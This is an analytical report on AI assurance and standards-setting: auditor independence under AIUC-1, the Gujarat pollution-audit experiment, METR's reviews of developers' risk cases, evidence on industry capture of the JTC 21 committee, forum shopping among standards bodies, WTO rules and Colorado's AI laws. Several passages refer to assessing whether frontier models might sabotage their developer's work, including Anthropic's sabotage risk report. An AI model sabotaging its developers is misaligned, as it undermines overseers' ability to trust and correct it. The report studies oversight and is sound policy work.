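The scheme also certifies agents in use, not the training of the models inside them, so a laboratory whose unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon would have no agent to submit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public.

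### When the audited company picks the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future fees has a reason to overlook faults. The auditor can do this without taking a bribe, by accepting a narrow scope, giving the company the benefit of the doubt on a missing record, or testing on a quiet day. The client can also switch to a more lenient firm.

A vendor seeking AIUC-1 certification chooses its own auditor, and Zeltser observes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC limits the problem by running the technical tests itself, so a lenient auditor cannot make them easier. But AIUC has its own conflicts of interest, because it writes the standard, helps clients meet it, tests them, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, a practice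 that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Many of the organizations involved with AIUC-1 also have more than one role. KPMG holds an AIUC-1 certificate, has joined the consortium that shapes the standard, and may develop what AIUC's co-founder calls a "broader assurance relationship". The Cloud Security Alliance helped develop AIUC-1 and now displays its certificates. BSI advertises AIUC-1 audits in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* and also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. In July 2025, BSI noted that AI developers provide many of Britain's hundreds of AI assurance services, which raised concerns about independence.

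None of this proves that a particular certificate is false. The auditors have reputations to protect, and AIUC supervises them to some extent. Sensiba's accreditation, for example, is provisional until it completes a "witness audit". But an auditor will be careful when it knows the accreditor is watching. Better evidence of how auditors behave when unobserved comes from another industry.

### The Gujarat experiment

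In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants used to choose and pay their auditors, much as AI companies do. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups. About half kept the old system for the two years of the experiment. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

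1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings soon after the audit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors wrote down passing figures regardless of the actual pollution.

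The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest or incompetent auditors. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

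The experiment changed several things together, so it cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Paying auditors centrally might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive carries over most directly. An AI auditor who needs repeat business is in the same position as a Gujarat auditor, and professional pride did not keep most of the Gujarat auditors honest. The size of the effect may not carry over, because Schellman and KPMG have international reputations to lose, while a small environmental consultancy in Gujarat had less at stake.

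Checking an AI auditor's work is also harder. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, which they can compare with a legal limit, but two teams that attack the same AI agent may honestly get different results because one thought of a better attack. Someone could still rerun the recorded attacks and look for results that the auditor left out or misdescribed.

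Assigning auditors at random requires a reasonable number of competent ones. Sensiba lists itself and five other firms as associated with AIUC-1, which is enough to choose an auditor at random for an AI agent that handles refunds. But very few organisations can judge whether a frontier model might sabotage its developer's work, and a developer would be reluctant to give one chosen at random access to an unreleased model.

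The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a regulator that could fine a plant or order it to close, so a truthful report gave the owner a reason to cut pollution. A company that fails a private AI certification may lose some sales, or it may not mention that it applied.

AIUC could adopt much of the Gujarat design without a new law. It already decides who may audit, so it could also assign auditors to vendors, collect the audit fees in a common fund and have a second firm repeat some of the work. Vendors might object to losing their choice of auditor, and a competing scheme might let them choose.

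### What the auditors propose

The Accord prompted auditors to ask for rules on their own profession. In November 2026 Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because the Accord does not define who may carry them out or what independence requires. Desai's proposals cover three areas:

- Qualifications: minimum requirements for assessors, who need both technical knowledge of models and experience of auditing controls, with independent review of the quality of their work.
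- Scope: defined criteria, published methods, and reports that state what the assessor examined, what it left out and any important findings.
- Conflicts: disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and a record of how the assessor manages them.

Schellman sells such assessments, as the article discloses, and was the first firm accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Minimum qualifications would benefit a firm that already has them and could keep cheaper competitors out. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary associated with the audit firm A-LIGN, acknowledges this interest and argues that a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

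The proposals can have merit despite the interest behind them. Disclosure would burden established firms too, and a report that listed what it left out would help customers who might otherwise take one agent's certificate as approval of the whole company. Desai also says that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls it reviews. Applying that principle to AIUC-1 would raise questions about AIUC, which helps clients close gaps before it tests them.

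But the proposals would not change the main incentive. They would require auditors to disclose that the client pays them, whereas the Gujarat experiment suggests that changing who pays and repeating the measurements matter more.

### Reviews without a certificate

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, reviews a developer's argument that its models are safe and publishes an opinion, but does not issue a pass or fail. It relies mainly on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models.

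METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more than once. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating research (METR, 2026). METR published the original review and an updated version, with an appendix describing its process and the changes between versions. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review, and promised a further review if other changes materially affected its opinions.

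The claims under review are hard to express in a certificate. According to METR, Anthropic argued in the 2025 report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope.

A certifier would have had to reduce all this to a pass or a fail. "Low risk" would probably have counted as a pass, and the certificate might then have stayed valid for a year, even though METR's reason for agreeing might no longer hold for the next, more capable model.

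However, a review of this kind is harder to use than a certificate. A hospital can more easily require a certificate in a contract than "a favourable METR review". METR also has no fixed list of requirements, so its opinions on two developers might not be comparable. It depends on developers for access to unpublished material, such as the unredacted drafts that Anthropic shared.

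## Who writes the text, and what counts as capture

Companies that will have to follow AI standards help write them, whether in SC 42, JTC 21 or the consortium behind a private scheme. Critics often call this capture, which implies that a rule meant to protect the public now serves the companies it governs. Most of the available evidence concerns JTC 21, the European committee. Capture would also matter most there, because the committee's standards can gain legal effect.

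### What capture means

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His examples included import quotas and occupational licences, which keep competitors out. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a French doctoral thesis, quotes a looser definition, under which capture is any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would count it as capture if a consumer group persuaded a ministry to ban a dangerous toy.

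Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). On their account, an industry captures a rule when it deliberately and repeatedly steers the rule away from the public interest and towards its own. Proving this takes three things:

- a baseline, meaning a defensible account of what the public interest requires
- a shift in the text away from that baseline and towards what the industry wanted
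- action by the industry that caused the shift

Suppose an early draft of a bias standard required the provider of applicant-ranking software to correct any gap of more than five percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women. The published version says only that the provider should consider such gaps. To prove capture, a critic would have to show that the public interest required a limit and that the committee dropped it because companies pressed it to. It would not be capture if the committee dropped the limit because statisticians had shown that it gave random results for small employers.

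Industry presence, reliance on expertise and open lobbying can all lead to capture, but none is proof of it. Ten company engineers in a group of 15 might write a strict text. When a committee accepts a company's argument that a test is unreliable, it is relying on expertise, and the public benefits if the argument is right. A company that argues against a clause under its own name is lobbying openly, so its opponents know whom they are answering. Capture also does not require a majority, because a few persistent objectors can hold up a text that needs consensus. The term "capture" fits poorly where companies openly write their own standards, as under the White House Accord, because there is no public drafting process to steer.

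Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the rule than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule. A vague harmonised standard could do harm, because a provider that followed it would gain a presumption of conformity with the law.

### Three counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, compiled its own from LinkedIn profiles and posts. Its report *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, identified 143 participants. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter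 for American ones.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. It said that more than 200 experts were registered, but that it had no official figures on whom they represented. But in February 2026, in its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

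JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out that questionnaire in March 2025. In June, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the questionnaire asked members about their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented, and that the results would appear in a later issue. The Commission says the results are on the committee's online platform, which outsiders cannot access. Its reply does not give the number of members who answered or the size of each group.

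Gornet made a third count, of the 218 people registered in Working Group 4, which was drafting a central standard on trustworthiness. As a member of the group, Gornet could see the list and looked up where each person worked. Three in four came from the private sector, but that category included everyone outside government and universities, even consumer organisations, so companies may have held less than three-quarters of the places.

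| Count | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | Online search for participants | 55% companies and consultancies | Misses people who do not mention their role online |
| Gornet | Employers of everyone registered in one working group | About 75% private sector | "Private" includes non-profit groups |
| Committee questionnaire, cited by the European Commission | Members describe themselves | More than half civil society, public authorities, academics and independents | No published response rate or breakdown |

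Corporate Europe Observatory's method may favour consultants and software sellers, who can win customers by advertising their committee work, though the organisation sees no reason to assume that it favours one group. An academic told Gornet that some people advertise this work without ever taking an active part. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, since members who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

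The two results could even describe the same committee, with seven consultants classified differently. Corporate Europe Observatory's percentages leave 29 people outside the groups it names. If all 29 worked for public authorities or similar bodies, they and the academics and civil society members would make up 65 of the 143, or 45%. If seven of the 24 consultants were self-employed and called themselves "independent" in the questionnaire, the total would rise to 72, just over half.

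### Why nobody can give a firm figure

Even a better survey would not show whom the consultants work for, which is the most important fact. The corporate share of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample would be 55% if all 24 consultants had AI companies as clients, and 38% if they all worked for charities.

The committee's records don't reliably show whom the experts work for. According to the European Commission, the membership list on the online platform gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Gornet found that participants in plenary meetings, where the national delegations meet, had to display only their name and country. Many working groups have begun to ask for employers too, but a consultant can name the consultancy. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from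 the meetings.

Headcounts also give a silent observer the same weight as a full-time drafter. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that only about 15 people were active across all the working groups. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. These estimates don't show whom those people represent.

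The evidence on some national committees is firmer because their standards bodies publish members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) puts the corporate share at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These committees decide how their countries vote on drafts, so who sits on them may matter more than who attends JTC 21's meetings.

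### Influence before the vote

By the time countries vote, a few people have usually settled most of the wording. A convenor runs each working group and steers it towards agreement. An editor collects the comments on a draft and directs the rewriting. If 40 comments arrive on a clause about bias, the editor can propose a compromise, and the group then argues about the editor's wording. The editor cannot impose a text, but a busy group may accept a reasonable proposal that is already drafted.

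Companies hold many, but not all, of these posts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified editors for seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering, and six of the editors were corporate representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

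Some companies supply the first text, as NIST does with its Zero Drafts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as input before anything has been drafted. A company has less to change if the standard stays close to its own policy.

Multinational companies can also join the national body of every country where they have an office. A company with staff in seven countries can have seven people support the same comment, while a small German firm has one. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft employees regularly lead the German, British and Irish delegations. The rules require heads of delegation to present the position their national committee agreed, but discussions often move beyond what the committee foresaw, and they then have to improvise.

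Delay can also be a tactic. One interviewee told Gornet that an objector can spend three hours on a paragraph until the other experts give up and leave. Others said that company experts resist numerical measures by arguing that the field is not mature enough. That argument is sometimes correct, so it is hard to tell an honest objection from a delaying one.

Consultants make companies' influence harder to detect, because the other people in the room see only the consultancy's name. An interviewee who works for a large technology company told Gornet that Chinese companies hire consultants to speak for them, and that American companies do too, though less often.

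### How far to trust the interviews

Gornet and a colleague interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024. Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on interviews with a smaller group of committee members and civil society representatives. Neither group was a random sample. Gornet notes that the experts probably agreed to talk mainly to defend their positions, and people outside large companies made the harshest accusations.

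An academic told Gornet that seven people from different countries objected to a proposal within ten seconds, and that all seven worked for the same company under the same team leader. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and had the same line manager. The accounts are so alike that they may come from one witness. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described the general practice on the record, recalling experts from one company who defended each other's comments on behalf of different countries.

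Admissions from inside industry carry more weight because the speakers had little to gain from them. The technology company's expert told Gornet, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying." The same person said that using consultants with undisclosed clients is even worse than ordinary corporate influence because it is not transparent. These statements are good evidence that companies try to shape the text, but they do not show which clauses changed as a result.

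### What it costs to take part

Standards bodies do not pay the experts who write for them. A trade union representative told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours a month of meetings, comments and reading, for two to five years. Working on all ten of JTC 21's main documents for the AI Act would therefore take 20 to 100 hours a month, and the upper figure is more than half of a full-time job. An expert from a small company told Gornet that one working group alone took about 300 hours a year.

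Participants told Galvagna that an expert who joins late or attends irregularly loses credibility, and some consumer groups lost their standing in national bodies because they had missed meetings. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

Travel adds to the cost of taking part. People can attend JTC 21's plenary meetings online for less, but one of Gornet's interviewees said that "everything is decided at the coffee break", which online attendees miss. Academics also risk harming their careers, because universities reward publications and standards don't name the people who wrote them. Many national bodies waive their fees for academics and small firms. An EU programme called StandICT offers grants to individual experts, but interviewees described the grants as small and unpredictable.

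The EU also funds four organisations to represent interests that companies might neglect. The European Commission gives the following yearly averages, which cover all their standards work, not only AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average yearly EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes a working group |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
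| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The four organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year for subjects that range from toys to lifts. ANEC also got money from a private foundation to train nine consumer specialists from eight countries to join their national AI committees. This helps because the four organisations themselves can comment on drafts and appeal against decisions but cannot vote. The largest grant goes to a business group representing small firms, which may want clearer rules than large firms do without wanting stricter rules.

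### The argument for capture, and the replies

The full argument has four steps:

1. Companies have the largest presence in the committees that write the standards they must follow.
2. These companies gain from lenient standards, while the public gains from stricter ones.
3. The procedures let participants with more staff and time shape the wording.
4. The published standards are therefore weaker than they would otherwise be.

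Defenders of the standards process accept that companies are heavily represented and argue that they should be, because they know how AI systems are used. An engineer who has run applicant-ranking software may know that recruiters rarely look beyond the first ten names, so a test of the whole list would miss discrimination in who reaches the top ten. The European Commission also points out that companies are the main users of the standards and must be able to apply them. It refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

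This is a convincing case for involving company engineers in the drafting, but it does not justify a consultant's failure to disclose a client. The committee could require disclosure without losing any expertise. The argument that companies must apply the text also has limits. Someone outside industry warned Gornet that precise but badly chosen requirements could put companies out of business, and that danger is real. But a company that calls a requirement unworkable may mean that it is impossible to meet, or only that it is expensive.

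One objection to the claim that companies want leniency is that they disagree among themselves. In the 2000s, Microsoft and IBM supported rival formats for office documents. ISO and IEC adopted the format IBM supported in 2006. They adopted Microsoft's in 2008, after it had failed a first vote and amid accusations of vote buying and packed committees. Companies' interests in AI also differ. An expert from a small company told Gornet that small firms generally want specific instructions, while large ones can afford to demonstrate compliance in other ways.

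Rivalry between companies makes it harder for one of them to write a standard around its own product, but it offers less protection when a requirement would cost them all money. Two competitors that fight over a file format may both be glad if a bias standard sets no maximum gap between groups.

Outsiders have had little effect on the text of some standards. ETUC's comments on one 60-page standard survived in a single footnote, and six years of work by ANEC on another changed one line. This seems to confirm that the procedures favour large companies, but it is weak evidence of exclusion. David Filip, who convenes an ISO/IEC working group on trustworthy AI, told Galvagna that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three of their lines in a finished text. The Commission can also push back. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) concludes that the EU has robust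 ways to intervene in private standard-setting, though using them could damage the standards bodies' legitimacy.

The conclusion that the standards are weaker as a result is the hardest to establish, because vague standards have other causes. A captured committee would produce a text without numerical thresholds, but a cautious one might too. Committee members told Galvagna that they avoided setting acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they thought lawmakers should. Gornet heard company experts and civil society representatives argue for similar texts, in which providers make and document their own decisions. The companies wanted freedom to set their own thresholds, and the civil society groups wanted transparency. Computer scientists, mostly from universities, wanted more technical detail to close loopholes.

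### The search for a weakened clause

The best evidence of capture would be a strict clause that industry pressure weakened during drafting. No such case in an AI standard appears to be public. Gornet and Corporate Europe Observatory both describe tactics in detail, but neither traces a clause from a stricter draft to a weaker published version.

The closest case to capture is the dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality-management standard for the AI Act. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the United States and large technology companies pushed hard for this. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also its editor in JTC 21. The standard did not meet the AI Act's baseline.

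But JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead, so the push did not move the final text towards what these companies wanted. Their motive is also unclear, since a company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 could sincerely prefer one worldwide standard to two. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and delay can benefit companies that would rather have no standard. But EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to be finished, so this dispute cannot explain why the others were late.

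The same expert described a second dispute, about the meaning of "risk". ISO's definition would have let a company balance harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. Nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 began to write standards for a law. The definition suits companies, but ISO had used a similarly broad one in its general guidance on risk since 2009, long before the AI Act. A committee can therefore produce wording that favours industry by copying an old text, without anyone steering it.

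Two cases from other fields come closer to proof. Both rest on what Chiara Giovannini of ANEC told Galvagna. In one, representatives of five dominant lift manufacturers drafted most of a European standard on lifts. They chose a colour contrast for the buttons that was too low for visually impaired people, and the Commission refused to cite the standard because it did not meet legal accessibility requirements. Her account does not cover whether an earlier draft was stricter or why the manufacturers chose that contrast.

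The other case concerns international limits on the surface temperature of household appliances. ANEC presented evidence from specialists in burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini believes they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. The companies kept lenient limits in place, which can harm the public as much as weakening strict ones.

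These examples show that capture of a technical clause is plausible, but not that it has happened in AI. Galvagna wrote in 2023 that nothing suggested JTC 21 was then putting industry practice ahead of evidence of better results for the public. The later accounts are more worrying, but they concern people's behaviour more than the wording of the standards.

To settle whether the imagined bias clause was captured, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments that led to the deletion of the five-point limit, and the names of the commenters' employers and clients. Only members of JTC 21 can read the drafts and comments, and the clients' names may not be recorded anywhere. This secrecy could hide capture, but it also prevents a company from proving that it asked for the deletion for a good reason.

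## How developers and governments choose among standards bodies

Forum shopping means choosing the body or scheme most likely to give the result one wants. Lawyers coined the term for plaintiffs who sue in whichever court seems most favorable to them. The worry about AI is that developers choose the most lenient standards body, since a company that fails to get the wording it wants from one committee may be able to get it from another.

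The term covers three separate choices:

- Where to propose a text. A developer with a draft testing protocol can offer it to a national body for SC 42, to IEEE or to an industry group.
- Which finished standard to adopt. A company that wants a certificate can apply for ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or IEEE's CertifAIEd mark.
- Which body to empower. A government that wants a law to rely on standards decides whose standards count.

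A government's choice of standard affects how much the other standards matter. If a law recognises only one standard, a developer gains no legal advantage by adopting a weaker one, but if the law accepts any "recognised framework", the developer can look for the one that is easiest to meet.

### The Lerner–Tirole model

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes the choice as a three-stage game. The owner of an idea picks a certifier, such as a standards body. The certifier studies the idea and decides whether to endorse it, sometimes after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the idea, but its endorsement is worth more to users.

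Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out a simple version, in which a user's benefit from the idea is

U = a + b + c

Here *a* is the quality that everyone can see, *b* is the quality that only the certifier can discover, and *c* stands for concessions to users, such as a free patent licence. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π(c). The certifier gives that profit a weight of α and endorses the idea if

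a + b + c + απ(c) ≥ 0

A certifier with α = 0 endorses only ideas that benefit users. As α rises, the certifier accepts worse ideas, because the sponsor's profit makes up for the users' losses. Users know how friendly the certifier is to the sponsor, but they cannot see *b*. They work out the lowest *b* the certifier would endorse, and adopt the idea if the average idea above that level would benefit them. The sponsor therefore wants the friendliest certifier that still convinces users.

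The model predicts that sponsors whose ideas already look more attractive will choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions. For example, a famous developer might need only an industry group's approval, while an unknown start-up might need a demanding examiner's approval to be believed.

### A worked example

The same logic works without concessions. Suppose 40% of the AI systems on a market are safe. A buyer gains 10 from a safe system and loses 10 from an unsafe one, but cannot tell them apart. Without a certificate, nobody buys, because the average system is worth −2. A developer can choose among certifiers that pass every safe system but differ in the share *f* of unsafe systems they also pass.

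Out of 100 systems, all 40 safe ones and a fraction *f* of the 60 unsafe ones receive a certificate. Buyers gain 400 from the certified safe systems and lose 600*f* from the certified unsafe ones, so they trust the certificate only if *f* is at most 2/3.

| Share of unsafe systems passed (*f*) | Systems certified | Unsafe among them | Buyers' total if they bought all certified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
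| 0 | 40 | 0% | +400 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 33% | +200 |
| 2/3 | 80 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 60% | −200 |

The developer picks the certifier with *f* = 2/3, which gives it an 80% chance of passing, compared with 40% at the strictest certifier. Half of the certified systems are then unsafe. Buyers are not deceived, since they know the certifier's record, but the certificate is only just informative enough to make them willing to buy.

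The result depends on what share of systems buyers initially believe are safe. If they believed only 20% were safe, they would trust a certificate only if *f* was at most 1/4. If they believed 50% were safe, they would accept a certificate even from a certifier that passed every system. This matches the model's prediction that a sponsor with a better reputation can use a friendlier certifier.

Suppose instead that an unsafe system still causes a total loss of 10, but the buyer bears only 5 of it and other people bear the rest. Buyers now gain 400 and lose 300*f*, so they have a net gain whatever *f* is. A certifier that passes everything is therefore enough to persuade them to buy, although its certificate contains no information. If buyers take all 100 systems, they gain 100 while other people lose 300. With the strictest certifier, buyers would gain 400 and nobody else would lose anything,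 but the developer chooses the certifier.

Many of the harms that AI standards are meant to prevent fall on third parties. An employer buys applicant-ranking software, but the rejected applicants suffer from its bias. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose AI model helped the attacker. In the model of certifier choice, users' distrust stops a sponsor from choosing an even friendlier certifier, and this restraint weakens as more of the harm falls on third parties.

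Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation could not improve on private choices when standards were mildly attractive, and that partial regulation reduced welfare when they were attractive. The simple version of their model includes only sponsors, certifiers and users, so these findings are a poor argument against regulating AI systems that endanger people outside these groups.

### What the data on standards bodies show

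To test the model, Chiao and colleagues built a database of nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. (A journal published the final version of the study in 2007.) They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from zero to four, with one point for each of these features:

- It is a special interest group, often a small, invitation-only body that can move quickly.
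- All its members are companies.
- It approves standards by simple majority, not by consensus or a larger majority.
- It was founded after 1995, the median year in the sample.

The researchers also scored the concessions each body required, which were commitments to license patents freely or on reasonable terms and to accept the body's rulings in disputes. As the model predicts, friendlier bodies demanded less (the correlation between the two scores was −0.53). Bodies that required free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Friendlier bodies were also more common in fields with mature standards, which the researchers used as a rough sign that the technology was attractive.

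The evidence is useful but limited. Only about one body in ten required free licences, and about as few had a binding dispute procedure, so the averages for these groups rest on few cases. The researchers found bodies through existing lists and referrals, and could include only those that had survived. They compared rulebooks, mostly as of October 2002, and did not observe any sponsor choosing between bodies.

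The concessions also concerned patents, not safety. Like a patent concession, a safety requirement costs the developer money and benefits the user. But a manufacturer can usually tell from a standard whether a patent licence is free, whereas a hospital may not notice that a standard omits an important test. Leniency could therefore be easier to hide in AI standards than in the standards of the bodies the study covered.

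The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger where a body had more rivals, and the typical body in the sample had about 13 others in its field. When there are few bodies, the opposite can happen in the model, and a friendly body demands large concessions because users would otherwise not trust its approval of weak ideas. AI has many competing frameworks for managing risk, but only one set of requested standards for the EU's AI Act. The model's main prediction therefore fits the American market for certificates better than European harmonised standards.

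Competition can also lead standards bodies to soften their rules. Reilly and Klerman (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argue that when plaintiffs can choose their court, judges who want more cases have a reason to favour plaintiffs. Standards bodies need participants and private schemes need paying customers, so they may have a similar reason to favour developers. A study of which body developers choose would miss this effect if every body had already softened its rules to keep developers.

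Something similar happened at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. According to Chiao and colleagues, ETSI proposed in 1993 that if a participant did not disclose an essential patent within 180 days of a project's start, others would automatically get a licence to use it. ETSI abandoned the rule in 1995 after pressure from information technology companies. The rule concerned patents rather than safety, and the companies may have had good objections to it, but it shows that a standards body can give in to companies without any of them leaving.

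### From SC 42 into Europe

A developer that wants the same wording in many countries has a good reason to start at the international level. Two agreements help international texts become European standards. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links IEC with CENELEC. Both are meant to keep these bodies from writing the same standard twice.

Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN can choose which of them leads a project and put the same draft to a vote of both memberships. If both approve, the text becomes an ISO standard and a European standard. Under the Frankfurt Agreement, new IEC drafts normally go to a parallel European vote. European committees can also vote to adopt an existing international standard, as JTC 21 has done with several SC 42 texts. The national bodies must then withdraw any conflicting national standards.

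A company that persuaded SC 42 to write "should test" instead of "shall test" could get that wording adopted in 34 European countries without another full round of drafting, though the European national bodies would still have to approve the text. Some of the same people may sit on both SC 42 and the European committee, which would make the European review less independent than it seems.

The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements allow an international standard to become a European one, but this does not automatically give it a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026, yet the Commission had already rejected it as a basis for the AI Act's quality-management duty. Developers seeking legal protection in Europe therefore still depend on the Commission's assessment.

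### Trade rules that favour international standards

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade directs governments towards international standards, except where they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation pursues certain aims, such as safety, and follows an international standard, other WTO members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can rebut that presumption.

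The EU lost a case under these rules in 2002. It had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". Peru complained, and the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have used the international standard as a basis for its regulation. The ruling put the burden on Peru to show that the standard was suitable for the EU's aims, so a government does not lose merely because it departs from an international standard.

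The same reasoning could apply to an AI regulation that demanded more than an SC 42 standard. The government would have a defence if the standard did not serve the regulation's purpose. The Commission's finding that ISO/IEC 42001 uses a different concept of risk from the AI Act could support such a defence. The agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a chatbot used over the internet, which could count as a service.

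The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, WTO members agreed on principles for developing international standards, including openness, transparency and consensus. The United States holds that any body following these principles qualifies, which could include IEEE. The EU has tended to give priority to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, where countries are represented. This dispute makes the choice of body matter more, since a developer whose preferred text counts as international can use it to argue against stricter national rules.

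These rules also restrain governments that would use standards to protect their own industries. A unique national test for chatbots might keep out foreign competitors without making anyone safer. But protectionist governments can be hard to distinguish from cautious ones, because both can depart from an international text and both will cite safety as the reason.

### US state laws that accept several standards

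A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows a named standard. US state legislators have differed on which standards should count, and they have changed their minds quickly.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created a defence for companies that discovered and corrected a violation of the state's rules on high-risk AI. The company also had to comply with both NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the law's own requirements. The attorney general could designate further frameworks. The company had to prove that it met the conditions for the defence.

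This test would have limited companies' ability to choose an easy framework. If the maker of the applicant-ranking software had chosen a ten-page industry checklist, it would have had to show that the checklist was as strict as the law. But the test did not apply to the two documents that the law named, and both let the company decide how much risk is tolerable.

Colorado then abandoned the approach. Its replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), names no AI standard and gives no defence for following one. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The attorney general said he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's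 *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The change ends forum shopping under the Colorado law, but it does not make the law stricter. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the replacement also dropped the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, annual impact assessments and the risk-management programme. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, let them correct wrong data and offer human review. Companies no longer need a standard to show that they manage risk well, because the law no longer requires them to show it.

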